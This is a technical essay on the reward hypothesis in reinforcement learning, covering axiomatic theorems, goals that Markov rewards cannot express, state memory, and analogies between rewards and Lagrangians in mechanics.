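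A single discount factor is still enough to describe the best behaviour. Pitis proves that, for any γ below 1, exactly one reward function gives the same optimal state values, action values and policy as the true preferences. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh mention a simpler construction, which gives a reward of 1 for doing what the desired policy would do and −1 for anything else. If a goal were only a policy to follow, the reward hypothesis would therefore be trivially true. The cliff example matters for agents that don't find the best policy, because an agent that never learned to jump would misjudge which path to stay on.

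Pitis instead derives the recursion from an agent's preferences over prospects, each of which is a state together with a plan for acting from then on. Besides the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the main requirement is dynamic consistency. If the agent prefers one plan to another for the time after an action, it must have the same preference before taking that action. The agent's utility functions over plans before and after the action therefore rank all gambles identically. By the uniqueness part of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the utility before the action must equal a constant plus a positive multiple of the utility after it. The constant is the reward and the multiple is the discount factor. Economists, including Richard Meyer in 1976 and Larry Epstein in 1983, had reached similar formulas decades earlier.

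Meyer and Epstein concluded that the multiple can't exceed 1, because repeating the same step for ever would otherwise produce unlimited utility. Pitis replies that some repetitions can't happen. Suppose an agent that tries to stay on the high path trips half the time and slides to the middle, from where it jumps to the low path. Even with γ = 1.2 on the high path, the value U of this plan is finite:

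U = 25 + 1.2 (½U + ½ × 80), so U = 182.5

Preferences like these satisfy all of Pitis's axioms but not the fifth axiom of Bowling and colleagues, which caps γ(t) at 1. The later paper *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) keeps the recursion but applies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms only to chance events in the environment, so an agent can place extra value on choosing for itself.

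### Memorylessness, additivity and path-obliviousness

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh rank histories, as Bowling and colleagues do, and reach Pitis's form of recursion by adding one axiom, memorylessness, to the original four. If the traveller prefers one continuation to another, memorylessness requires the same preference after any beginning that leads to the same state. Each transition then needs two numbers, a reward and a positive multiplier for everything that follows. They also consider two stronger axioms, each of which gives utility a simpler form.

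| Axiom added to the first four | Utility | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal γ-indifference | r(t) + γ(t)u(h) | 0 to 1 |
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(h) | Any positive number |
| Additivity | r(t) + u(h) | Always 1 |
| Path-obliviousness | φ(last state) − φ(first state) | Always 1 |

Memorylessness allows a sequence of two better options to rank below a sequence of two worse ones. Suppose the traveller can spend the first evening at a party, which earns 3 but multiplies the value of the next day by 0.1, or at a quiet dinner, which earns 2 and has a multiplier of 1. Taken separately, the party is better than the dinner, and the beach is better than the museum. But the party followed by the beach is worth 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 3.4, while the dinner followed by the museum is worth 2 + 1 × 2 = 4. The Bellman equation ranks the two sequences correctly because it includes the multiplier, but an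 agent that compared rewards alone would go to the party.

Additivity rules this out because it requires that changing a shared beginning never affects a comparison, even when the beginning occurs in only one branch of a gamble. This forces the multiplier to be 1. A coin toss between a history h and nothing is as good as a toss between nothing and h. By additivity, adding t before the heads outcome in each gamble keeps them equally good, so a toss between t·h and nothing is as good as a toss between t and h. Then r(t) + m(t)u(h) = r(t) + u(h), so m(t) = 1 unless u(h) is zero. These last two gambles are the ones in temporal γ-indifference with γ(t) = 1, and Bowling and colleagues prove that additivity is equivalent to that special case.

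Path-obliviousness is an even stronger condition, under which only the first and last states of a history matter. This holds in chess and freestyle swimming but not in gymnastics, where judges score the whole performance. Under this condition, the value of a history is the change in a single quantity φ, called a potential, so a history that ends where it began has zero value. Extra rewards of this form are the ones that Ng and colleagues found could be added without changing the best behaviour.

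Bowling and colleagues also show that memorylessness matches their fifth axiom once they remove the cap of 1 on γ(t). They state this for γ(t) ≥ 0, but their proof works only for γ(t) > 0. If t ends an episode and γ(t) = 0, the traveller is indifferent between all continuations after t, even those that would otherwise differ in value, and memorylessness forbids that. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh don't need γ(t) = 0, because the environment in their model can stop the process.

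They also draw a different conclusion about the reward hypothesis. Sutton's wording refers to a "cumulative sum", which they take to cover only additive preferences, since memoryless preferences need a second signal for the multiplier. Bowling and colleagues also count a sum with varying discount factors as cumulative. The two readings differ less when no multiplier exceeds 1. A multiplier of 0.9, like a discount factor, can then be interpreted as a 10% chance that the process stops, so a plain sum of rewards is enough if the designer may alter when it stops. A multiplier of 1.2 can't be interpreted this way because a probability can't exceed 1.

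## Goals that a reward on single steps cannot express

Some ordinary goals break one of the five axioms, and others do not fit the assumption that a goal is a ranking of histories. The distinction matters to a designer because adding memory to the state fixes only some of these failures.

### Acceptable and unacceptable policies

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers a designer who knows how an agent should behave and looks for a reward that produces this behaviour. In the simplest version, the designer sorts the deterministic policies, which fix one action for each state, into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A Markov reward expresses the task if all acceptable policies have the same value from the starting state and every unacceptable policy has a lower value.

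Suppose someone exercises every morning and evening, by running or swimming, and wants to do each once a day. The two states are morning and evening, and two of the four policies are acceptable. Whatever rewards we attach to the sessions,

V(run, swim) + V(swim, run) = V(run, run) + V(swim, swim)

because both sides contain the same four rewards. So the two acceptable policies can't both be worth more than the two unacceptable ones. Abel and colleagues prove this for an abstract pair of states and actions. They also mention a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

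Changing the discount factor or the transition probabilities would not help. An agent can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering the value. The two acceptable policies differ in both states, so if one were worse than the other, changing it into an optimal policy would first produce an unacceptable policy at least as good. If both were optimal, either session would be optimal both morning and evening, so running twice would be optimal too.

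The other failure involves a state that the agent never reaches. Suppose a night guard should stay in the lobby, but should walk slowly if ever on the roof. Two guards who stay in the lobby collect the same rewards, even if one would walk slowly on the roof and the other would run, so no reward makes only the careful guard acceptable.

Bowling and colleagues trace the two failures to different causes. The guard's task violates the assumption that two policies rank equally if they produce the same histories with the same probabilities. The assumption seems easy to defend, because a designer who cares about the roof presumably thinks the guard might end up there. Once the model includes even a small chance of that, a reward can distinguish the two policies.

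The exercise task violates temporal γ-indifference. After a morning run, a swim is better than a run, but after a morning swim, a run is better. Under the axiom, the first session can shrink the difference between two continuations but can't reverse it, because γ(t) is never negative. Bowling and colleagues also doubt that a policy describes a goal well, since an agent that already has its policy has nothing left to work out.

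A goal can also depend on what an agent could do, as in the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call such tasks modal. The same history can satisfy this instruction in a building with unlocked doors and violate it in one where the doors lock behind the agent, so the goal is not a ranking of histories. In any single environment, an ordinary reward can express this goal by penalising every state from which the agent cannot return to the start. But no single reward works in all environments, and someone has to identify those states before writing the reward, which removes much of the benefit of letting an agent learn in unfamiliar surroundings.

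### How often does a reward exist?

Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or proves that none exists. It uses a policy's occupancy, the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes each action in each state. A policy's value is the sum of its occupancies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward, so requiring one policy to be better than another gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Standard software can solve a list of such inequalities. The algorithm keeps the list manageable by comparing acceptable policies only with unacceptable ones that differ from them in one action.

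In their first experiment, they used this algorithm to measure how often randomly chosen tasks have a reward. The standard environment had four states, three actions, random transition probabilities and γ = 0.95. It therefore had 81 deterministic policies, of which each task usually made two acceptable. For each setting they tested 200 tasks, and they varied six things in turn:

- the number of states
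- the number of actions
- the discount factor
- the number of acceptable policies
- the randomness of the transitions
- how much the acceptable policies differed from one another

In nearly every setting, some tasks had no reward that expressed them. Such tasks became more common as the set of acceptable policies grew and as the policies in it differed more from one another, which fits the argument about changing one action at a time.

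More tasks could be expressed by a reward when acceptable policies were allowed to differ in value, as long as they all scored higher than the unacceptable ones. For example, suppose someone runs or swims twice a day and objects only to swimming both times. If each run earns 1 and each swim earns 0, then without discounting, running twice scores 2, doing one of each scores 1 in either order, and swimming twice scores 0. No reward gives the three acceptable policies the same value without giving it to swimming twice as well. Tasks that no reward could express were not rare in the experiment, but people don't choose their goals at random, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a designer would meet one.

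The second experiment used a small grid with a goal worth 1 and a fire worth −1, where the agent slipped sideways on 35% of its moves. Abel and colleagues accepted only two policies, both extremely cautious. Next to the fire, the agent had to aim at right angles to its route and rely on slipping to make progress. They trained it with Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, in 50 runs of 250 episodes with 10 steps each. With a reward from their algorithm, the agent quickly learned an acceptable policy. With the usual reward, it learned slightly different behaviour on average. This is unsurprising, because the algorithm designed its reward from the acceptable policies, and Abel and colleagues note that the usual reward expresses a different objective.

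A reward made in this way for one environment may not work in another. In one example, two environments have the same states, actions and acceptable policies, but the action that stays in the current state in one environment switches states in the other, and vice versa. Each environment has a suitable reward that depends only on the state, but one of these rewards must favour the first state and the other must favour the second, so no such reward works in both.

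### Limits on averages

A constrained goal is to maximise one quantity while keeping others within limits. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives the example of a government that wants to limit the spread of a virus while maintaining economic productivity. In the usual model, the agent receives several rewards and maximises the expected total of one, subject to the expected total of each of the others reaching a threshold.

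Szepesvári's example has a left and a right state, and γ = 0, so only the first step counts. In the left state, the agent can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns 1 of the main reward and −1 of the second. In the right state, it can only stay, and it earns 1 of each. The second reward must average at least 0. Suppose the agent starts on the left with probability 0.8 and moves right from there with probability q. The averages are

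main reward: 0.2 + 0.8q
second reward: 0.2 − 0.8q

The largest permitted q is 0.25, which gives a main reward of 0.4. An agent that can't randomise has to stay on the left every time and gets a main reward of only 0.2. The best q also depends on how often the agent starts on the left, and would be two thirds if it started there with probability 0.6. The Bellman equation, by contrast, gives each state a best action that does not depend on how the agent got there.

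Multiplying the second reward by a weight λ and adding it to the main reward turns the constrained problem into a Lagrange function, but no value of λ makes q = 0.25 the only optimal choice. With the combined reward, moving right earns 1 − λ and staying earns 0. The agent should always move if λ is below 1 and always stay if λ is above 1. At λ = 1, all policies are equally good, including those that break the limit. Szepesvári calls the belief that the right weight solves the problem the "scalarization fallacy".

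The limit in Szepesvári's example makes randomising strictly better than every deterministic policy. No Markov reward can do this in an ordinary discounted problem with finitely many states and actions, because such a problem always has a deterministic optimal policy. A policy's value is also linear in its occupancy, so a mixture of two policies never has a higher value than the better of the two.

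Single-reward methods can still help if the weight keeps changing during training, rising when the agent breaks the limit and falling when the agent is well within it. Szepesvári simulated this with one state and two actions. The policy settled at the right mixture when the weight adjusted faster than the policy, but when the policy adjusted faster, it kept swinging from one extreme to the other. Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis is too narrow for problems with such limits, but recommends that researchers understand the single-reward case first.

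Bowling and colleagues identify which axioms such goals break, using an environment where the agent chooses twice between two actions, L and R. Suppose a delivery van earns £5 and uses one unit of a pollution allowance each time it takes road L. Each time it takes road R, it earns nothing and gains one unit. The average change in the allowance must not be negative.

| Route | Earnings | Change in allowance |
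|---|---|---|
| LL | £10 | −2 |
| LR or RL | £5 | 0 |
| RR | £0 | +2 |

The company prefers LR to LL, because LL breaks the limit. But the preference reverses when each is mixed equally with RR, which violates independence. A coin toss between LR and RR earns £2.50 on average, while one between LL and RR earns £5 and just meets the limit, so the company prefers the second. The preferences also violate continuity. The company ranks LR above RR and RR above LL, so continuity requires some gamble between LR and LL to be exactly as good as RR. But any chance of LL makes the gamble break the limit and puts it below RR.

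Whether this counts against the axioms depends on why the limit exists. The preference is hard to defend for a single van on a single day, because the company forbids LL but allows a coin toss that could lead to LL and the same pollution. A company with 1,000 vans has a better reason, since sending half of them on each route balances the allowance. But the outcome that matters is then what the whole fleet does, and the company could rank those outcomes without breaking either axiom.

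### Risk

A cautious agent may accept a lower average return to make its return more predictable. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose the two values of the first reward are equally likely, and the agent's score is the mean of its total reward minus three times the variance of that total.

| Second reward | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Score |
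|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Always 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Same as the first | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Opposite of the first | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The best policy is to take the opposite of the first reward. An agent that doesn't remember the first reward can't do this, and it scores at most 0.75 even if it chooses at random. But any Markov reward on these states has an optimal policy that needs no memory, so no Markov reward on them can express this goal.

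Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to the fifth axiom and propose adding the first reward to the state. The variance penalty also violates independence, which they do not mention here. The agent prefers a guaranteed total of 2, which scores 2, to a guaranteed total of 0, which scores 0. Replacing each with an even chance of that total or 0 reverses the order, because the first option then scores 1 − 3 = −2 and the second still scores 0. The agent would therefore refuse a free even chance of gaining 2, which is a good reason to reject the variance penalty as a description of sensible caution.

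Economists usually describe caution with a utility that grows more and more slowly as the total reward rises, such as its square root. This satisfies the first four axioms but can break the fifth, because an earlier reward can reverse the agent's preference between two continuations. Suppose an agent with square-root utility must choose between a certain 5 and an even chance of 16 or nothing. Starting from zero, it takes the certain 5, since √5 ≈ 2.24 exceeds the gamble's expected utility of ½√16 = 2. If it already has 100, the gamble's expected utility is about 10.39 and the certain 5 gives about 10.25, so it gambles.

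Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can express such a utility in general. If two Markov rewards rank all infinite paths in the same way, and γ is at least 0.5, one return must equal a constant plus a positive multiple of the other. Square roots, logarithms and exponentials do not have this form. The proof covers every sequence of states and actions, including impossible ones. They note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where each state can follow only one history and so already identifies the full past.

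People also violate independence more directly. In a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Removing an 89% chance of $1 million from both options in the first choice gives the second choice, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain $1 million to prefer the 11% chance of $1 million too. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues take this to show that reward cannot express some risk-sensitive goals. Bowling and colleagues reply that people's choices are not the same as their goals. That reply works if the choice is a mistake, but it doesn't persuade someone who, after hearing the argument, still thinks certainty is worth a lower expected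 payoff.

### Several objectives and incomparable values

Two rewards can express the exercise task. One counts runs, the other counts swims, and each must reach 1 per day. Running twice scores 2 and 0, which fails, while running once and swimming once scores 1 and 1, which passes. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that a list of rewards with thresholds can characterise any set of deterministic policies. The restriction to deterministic policies matters because someone who tosses a coin before every session also averages one run and one swim per day, meeting both thresholds, but often runs or swims twice in a day.

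Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can rank all policies the same way as a multi-objective goal only if the goal is equivalent to a weighted sum of the objectives. Tossing a coin to choose between two policies averages their scores on each objective and their values under the single reward. Only a weighted sum, possibly with an added constant, preserves averages in this way. The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem in 1955, in which the objectives are the utilities of different people.

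The theorem concerns the whole ranking of plans, not just the best one, because learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex environment. It rules out goals such as maximising the worst of several scores, except in trivial cases. If one plan scores 10 and 0 on two objectives and another scores 0 and 10, each has a worst score of 0, but a coin toss between them averages 5 on both, so its worst average is 5. The independence axiom rules out a mixture of two equally good plans being better than either. But a parent with one ticket and two children may well prefer tossing a coin to choosing a child. A defender of the axiom can say that "received the ticket after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "received the ticket", so the history should record the toss.

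Incomparable values raise a different problem. The philosopher Ruth Chang, whom Abel and colleagues cite in *Three Dogmas*, observes that a stick can't be greater than a billiard ball except in some respect, such as length or mass. Likewise, there may be no common measure for a walk on the beach and a breakfast. Completeness allows indifference, but incomparability is not indifference. Someone indifferent between two careers would choose one if its salary were slightly higher, but many people who can't rank two careers still couldn't rank them after that change.

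A list of rewards can represent this if one option counts as better only when it is at least as good on every item and better on at least one. But this rule leaves many pairs of options unranked, and an agent still has to act. Abel and colleagues recommend knowing what the axioms exclude and being open to other ways of describing goals, such as constraints and logical formulas, though they don't propose abandoning reward.

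### Adding memory to the state

The standard fix is to add to the state whatever the goal depends on. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. If the state records whether a request is outstanding, the reward is Markov. In the exercise task, the evening state becomes two states, "evening after a run" and "evening after a swim", and the reward in each is 1 for doing the other activity.

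*Rewarding Behaviors*, a paper from the 1990s, introduced an algorithm that makes this conversion automatically once the designer describes which histories to reward. The reward machine, a more recent device, is a small automaton that tracks which stage of a task the agent has reached and chooses the reward accordingly. If the designer can't say what the agent needs to remember, the agent may have to learn it. The 2019 paper combines methods for learning automata with standard reinforcement learning and proves that some combinations eventually find an optimal policy.

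Other ways to specify goals can't express every goal either. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that reward machines and linear temporal logic can both express a task like the exercise one. But when nothing is random, a policy either satisfies a formula or doesn't, so temporal logic alone can't rank three policies from best to worst. Long-run average reward ignores anything that happens only once.

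For goals that depend on the accumulated return, the natural thing to remember is a running total. Ávila Pires and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call this total the stock, c. The agent chooses a policy according to the distribution of c + G, where G is the return still to come, and the designer supplies the rule for ranking distributions. After a reward r, with G′ for the return from the next step,

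c + r + γG′ = γ[(c + r)/γ + G′]

so the next stock is (c + r)/γ, and the problem has the same form as before. This covers the square-root utility, and Abel and Ho mention goals such as keeping a return within a given range.

Some objectives cannot be solved backwards even when the agent knows the stock. Take the variance example with no discounting. If the first reward was 1, the agent can choose between a certain total of 2 and a certain total of 1. Neither has any variance, so 2 looks better. If the first reward was 0, a total of 1 looks better than 0. Solving backwards therefore leads to "always take 1", which scores 0.75, while the best plan scores 1. The best plan requires an agent that has just received a 1 to refuse another, because this reduces the variance across both possible first rewards, even though a first reward of 0 can no longer occur. A designer who already knows the best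 plan can write a reward on the enlarged state that makes it optimal, but no reward reproduces the objective's whole ranking of plans.

Whether memory helps depends on which condition the goal breaks:

| Goal | Condition it breaks | Effect of adding memory |
|---|---|---|
| Run once and swim once a day | Temporal γ-indifference | A Markov reward exists |
| Square-root utility of the total | Temporal γ-indifference | A Markov reward exists |
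| Variance penalty | Independence, among others | A reward can select the best policy but not match the ranking |
| Limit on an average | Independence and continuity | None in general |
| Incomparable values | Completeness | None |
| Behaviour in a state never reached | Equal histories rank equally | None |

A larger problem is that memory adds states. Remembering one yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, and remembering 20 multiplies it by about a million. A running total can take so many values that the agent has to approximate. Learning also slows down, because the agent must learn about each version of a state separately unless it can generalise. In the extreme case, the state contains the entire history. The first four axioms are then enough for a reward to exist, but the agent never visits the same state twice, and the Bellman equation saves no work.

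### Critiques from evolution and planning

Mani Hamidi and Terrence Deacon, in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, accept the Markov Reward Theorem but argue that living things do not satisfy its axioms. They first argue that completeness fails, because evolution keeps producing organisms that survive in different ways, and there is no fact about whether grass is better than grasshoppers. Evolution selects organisms that are good enough to persist and does not maximise anything.

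This is a reasonable description of evolution, but it is less clear that it describes a goal. Even if species have no overall ranking, that doesn't show that a grasshopper's own preferences are incomplete. Someone who denies that evolution has goals can accept everything Hamidi and Deacon say about evolution and still keep the reward hypothesis.

Their second argument is about individual organisms. An animal has to keep its body temperature, water and acidity within lethal limits rather than maximise them. Hamidi and Deacon think these limits are the problem, and they compare gathering food within a "survival budget" of risk to a constrained goal, which can violate independence and continuity. They concede that having many drives is not a problem in itself, because a fixed formula can combine the drives and the state can include the circumstances that change their weights.

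However, the violation in the van example came from a limit on an average, and a body's limits apply to what actually happens. A bird that gets too cold tonight dies even if it was warm enough on average. An ordinary reward can give the bird a reason to stay away from these limits if death is treated as a state in which no more rewards arrive. The argument that a single reward cannot express the animal's goal works only if the animal has a fixed maximum probability of dying, and does not accept a little more risk for a lot more food. Hamidi and Deacon also cite evidence that individual dopamine neurons carry different signals, and that artificial agents made of several competing parts do better in changing environments than agents with one combined reward. These findings suggest that separate signals help with learning, but a single reward could still express the goal they serve.

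Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, propose planning without a reward function. Their model specifies f(s, a), the probability that an action achieves the goal, and c(s, a), the probability that it violates no constraint. The agent maximises κ(s), the probability of achieving the goal before any violation:

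κ(s) = maxₐ [ f(s, a)c(s, a) + (1 − f(s, a))c(s, a) E κ(s′) ]

For example, if every attempt succeeds with probability 0.2 and is safe with probability 0.9, then κ = 0.18 + 0.72κ, so κ is about 0.64. Ringstrom and Schrater's agent also records when and where it is likely to succeed or fail. In their main illustration, a honey badger has to bring honey and flowers to a friend, find a key to a mountain pass and drink often enough to survive. The badger can work out short plans separately, join them and predict their combined effects. They argue that a value function can't support this, because it merges all these events into one number and becomes useless when the goal changes.

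The equation for κ nevertheless has the same form as the Bellman optimality equation of the Markov Reward Theorem, with reward f(s, a)c(s, a) and a discount factor, (1 − f(s, a))c(s, a), that varies with the state and action. A reward can therefore express the goal of maximising the chance of success, and the case for the new method depends on how easily an agent can reuse and inspect its plans. Ringstrom and Schrater go beyond a single reward in one respect. Among the actions that maximise κ, their agent picks the one that reaches the goal soonest, so the smallest gain in probability outweighs any saving of time, which violates continuity.

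## Reward in the place of a Lagrangian

Guo and Schölkopf bring in the reward hypothesis because they have a clear goal but no way to calculate progress towards it. The goal is for a learner to reach a chosen error on unseen data after as few observations as possible. In their comparison with Fermat's principle, the observations form a path, the number of observations corresponds to travel time, and the best path takes the least time. The comparison assumes that all observations are about equally informative. The slides *Physics of Learning, and Structure* (Guo, 2025) leave open how to measure time when they aren't.

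The demonstration uses linear regression, which predicts an answer from a weighted sum of inputs. The learner can plan the path in advance because the expected error depends on which inputs it measures, not on the answers it gets. Suppose there are two unknown weights, and each measurement is informative about only one of them. The learner should alternate between the weights, because after four measurements the average squared error is proportional to ½ + ½ = 1 if it divides them equally, and to ⅓ + 1 ≈ 1.33 if it uses three on one weight.

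No such formula exists for a neural network, and the learner can't know how much an observation will reduce the error on unseen data. Guo and Schölkopf therefore use a reward r(s, a) to represent the unknown progress at each step. They attribute reinforcement learning's success in games and checkable mathematics to well-defined rewards, and say that other applications need a carefully designed reward model.

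When its axioms hold, the reward hypothesis guarantees that some reward ranks the paths correctly, but that reward need not be the progress made at each step.

### Rewarding progress

The obvious way to reward progress is to pay the learner for each drop in error. If Eₖ is the error after k observations, the reward is Eₖ − Eₖ₊₁, and the rewards for n observations add up to

(E₀ − E₁) + (E₁ − E₂) + … + (Eₙ₋₁ − Eₙ) = E₀ − Eₙ

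The intermediate errors cancel, so the sum depends only on the first and last errors, as in the path-oblivious preferences of Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh. The table compares this reward, with and without discounting, to a reward of −1 per observation until the error reaches a target of 0.1.

| Errors | Sum of drops | Sum with γ = 0.9 | −1 per observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.87 | −2 |
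| 1.0, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.82 | −2 |
| 1.0, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.813 | −3 |
| 1.0, 0.4, 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.825 | −3 or lower |

Without discounting, the first three paths are equally good, although one takes an extra observation. So this reward does not reflect the speed that Guo and Schölkopf wanted to measure. It works only if the number of observations is fixed and the goal is the lowest final error.

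A discount factor distinguishes the paths. For two observations, the discounted sum is E₀ − (1 − γ)E₁ − γE₂, so the middle error, E₁, now counts and early progress earns more reward. But the fourth path, which misses the target, now scores higher than the second, which reaches it. *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that discounted drops in error no longer cancel exactly, and suggests giving a single reward at the end instead.

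A reward of −1 per observation expresses the original goal directly, and Guo mentions it as a way to include speed. But every observation before the target earns the same reward, so the reward doesn't show whether the learner is getting closer. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) uses both kinds of reward on a task where an AI agent has to train a model to a loss of 3.28. The baseline agent is penalized for the time it takes to reach the target. The proposed method rewards the reduction in loss, with bonuses for reaching the target, and separately subtracts an estimated amount of reward for each second.

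Researchers already use drops in error to choose training data for language models. In *RL-Guided Data Selection for Language Model Finetuning*, Jha, Gupta and Nandi (2025) divide a dataset into clusters and let an agent add one cluster at a time until it has selected 5% of the clusters. The reward is the change in the logarithm of a small model's validation loss. The sum of these rewards depends only on the end points, which does no harm here because only the final selection matters. They then train a larger model on the selected data and compare it with one trained on the full dataset.

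| Dataset | Accuracy with all data | Best accuracy with 5% |
|---|---|---|
| MetaHate | 83.2% | 94.0% |
| GooglePlay | 68.1% | 68.4% |
| MMLU | 49.4% | 45.7% |
| ANLI | 64.8% | 57.6% |

The selected data did better than the full dataset in two cases and worse in the other two. The best selection algorithm also varied between datasets, so a user would not know in advance which one to choose.

*DynamixSFT* (Shin, Ji and colleagues, 2025) chooses between whole datasets during training. At regular intervals, it tries one training step on a batch from each dataset, measures the relative drop in loss, and samples more from the datasets with larger drops. With 16 datasets and an 8-billion-parameter model, the average score on ten benchmarks was 52.6, compared with 50.0 for sampling in proportion to dataset size.

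Shin and colleagues justify looking only one step ahead on the grounds that the drops add up to the total reduction in loss, but taking the largest drop at each step doesn't necessarily maximise that total. Suppose one dataset lowers the loss from 1.0 to 0.4 and then to 0.1, while another lowers it from 1.0 to 0.9 and then to 0.05. Picking the larger first drop gives the worse final result. The Bellman equation avoids this mistake by adding the value of the next state to the immediate reward. Shin and colleagues also use relative drops, whose intermediate terms don't cancel when summed. These drops add up to 1.35 for the first path in the table of errors and 0.99 for the second.

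### When reward is minus a Lagrangian

Unlike a particle's Lagrangian, a reward comes from outside, from a designer or the environment, and needn't be kinetic minus potential energy. The 9 points for running a good machine and the −5 for a repair, for example, are not energies. Guo and Schölkopf accept that their derivation of the Bellman equation does not reveal a Lagrangian for learning. They use "Lagrangian" in the derivation to mean a Lagrange function, which *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) warns readers not to confuse with the Lagrangian of physics.

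In one special case, the match with mechanics is exact. Blumenthal and colleagues consider an agent that chooses its own velocity, so that ẋ = u, with no randomness and with a fixed place and time of arrival. If its reward per unit of time is

r(x, u) = −L(x, u)

then its total reward is −S, and the path with the most reward is the one with the least action integral. The value function is minus the smallest action integral that remains between the present position and the destination.

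The match holds only for paths that minimise S. Once a mass on a spring has moved for more than half a period, its path is a saddle point of S, and adding a large enough slow wobble to the path can lower S by any amount. An agent with reward −L would therefore have no upper limit on its total reward and no best path, whereas the mass still follows its stationary path.

The same case shows how mechanics replaces velocity with momentum. The Legendre transform of L is

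H(x, p) = max over u of [pu − L(x, u)]

For a particle with L = ½mu² − U(x), pu − L is largest when u = p/m, so p is the momentum mu. Substituting this u gives H = p²/2m + U(x), the total energy. With r = −L, the expression pu − L becomes pu + r(x, u), which the agent maximises at each moment if p is the rate at which its future reward increases with x.

In general, the velocity is some function g(x, u) of the state and the action, and the match no longer holds. Blumenthal and colleagues describe a rocket whose state is its position, velocity and remaining fuel, and whose action is its thrust. The thrust changes the velocity, but the position always changes at the rate set by the current velocity. The rocket therefore can't follow every nearby curve through its states, whereas Hamilton's principle compares the path with all of them. If each velocity comes from exactly one action, we can rewrite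 the reward in terms of state and velocity and call its negative a Lagrangian, but this Lagrangian need not split into kinetic and potential energy.

When Guo and Schölkopf compare their equations with Hamilton's, they describe the reward as replacing the Lagrangian but don't mention that the two have opposite signs. They also identify the velocity ẋ with f(s, a), without mentioning that f(s, a) in their derivation gives the next state rather than the rate of change.

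The sign is easy to miss because a function and its negative have the same stationarity condition. Nguyen and Bajaj (2024), in *A Differential and Pointwise Control Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, build a reward that looks like a Lagrangian, r = ½|a|² − F(s), where F is an energy that the agent should reduce. Each action moves the state by a small multiple of a. They intend the first term to discourage large moves, but an agent that maximised this reward would earn more by making them. Their stationarity condition sets the momentum equal to the action, but such a condition can hold at the worst action as well as the best.

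A reward that reproduces a physical motion need not be minus the usual Lagrangian. In *The Reward Function and the Least Cost Principle for Gravitation*, Moreno-Bote (2026) treats particles as agents that choose their accelerations and are penalized for squared acceleration, then works out which reward would make Newtonian gravity optimal. This reward is high when two particles move quickly relative to each other, and lower when they move directly towards or away from each other. It differs from kinetic minus potential energy but gives the same orbits. Someone who knows only the orbits therefore can't tell which reward produced them, so finding a reward that fits a system is weak evidence that the system pursues it.

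### The Lagrangian that Guo and Schölkopf postulate

Guo and Schölkopf go on to propose an explicit Lagrangian for learning. Active learning and reinforcement learning choose which data to see, whereas ordinary training accepts the data it is given. By the analogy with Fermat's principle, ordinary training would then seem less efficient, and they propose the Lagrangian to avoid this conclusion. Their general postulate is that learning searches for stationary paths. For a model with P parameters θ, they propose

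L = (1/2P) (∇ℓ)ᵀ F⁻¹ (∇ℓ) − ℓ

Here ℓ is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the data, and ∇ℓ is its slope with respect to the parameters. F is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the model's probabilities change with the parameters. F was chosen because its inverse is the smallest variance that an unbiased estimate can have. The first term stands for kinetic energy and the second for potential energy.

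They conclude that a stationary solution must be a maximum likelihood estimate, the parameters under which the data are most probable. But their calculation assumes that the average slope of ℓ is zero, which is already the condition for such an estimate, and their equation doesn't impose that condition. For example, if θ is the mean of a bell curve with variance 1, then ℓ = −½(x − θ)² plus a constant, with F = 1 and P = 1. The Euler–Lagrange equation becomes ℓ″ = −1, which is true for every θ.

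The next step leads to Adam, a widely used method for training neural networks that divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. Guo and Schölkopf treat the parameters as a particle of mass 1/P and set its kinetic energy equal to the first term of their Lagrangian. They take the velocity to be F^(−1/2)∇ℓ, which resembles Adam's update. However, this equation fixes only the particle's speed, so its direction is a further assumption.

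Other attempts to derive training methods from mechanics need more than this Lagrangian contains:

- Heredia (2026), in *From Adam to Adam-Like Lagrangians*, argues that a faithful continuous version of Adam must depend on the whole past path, because its running averages do. Heredia's Lagrangian therefore refers to earlier times as well as the present, and so gives up the step-by-step structure that returns and ordinary action integrals share.
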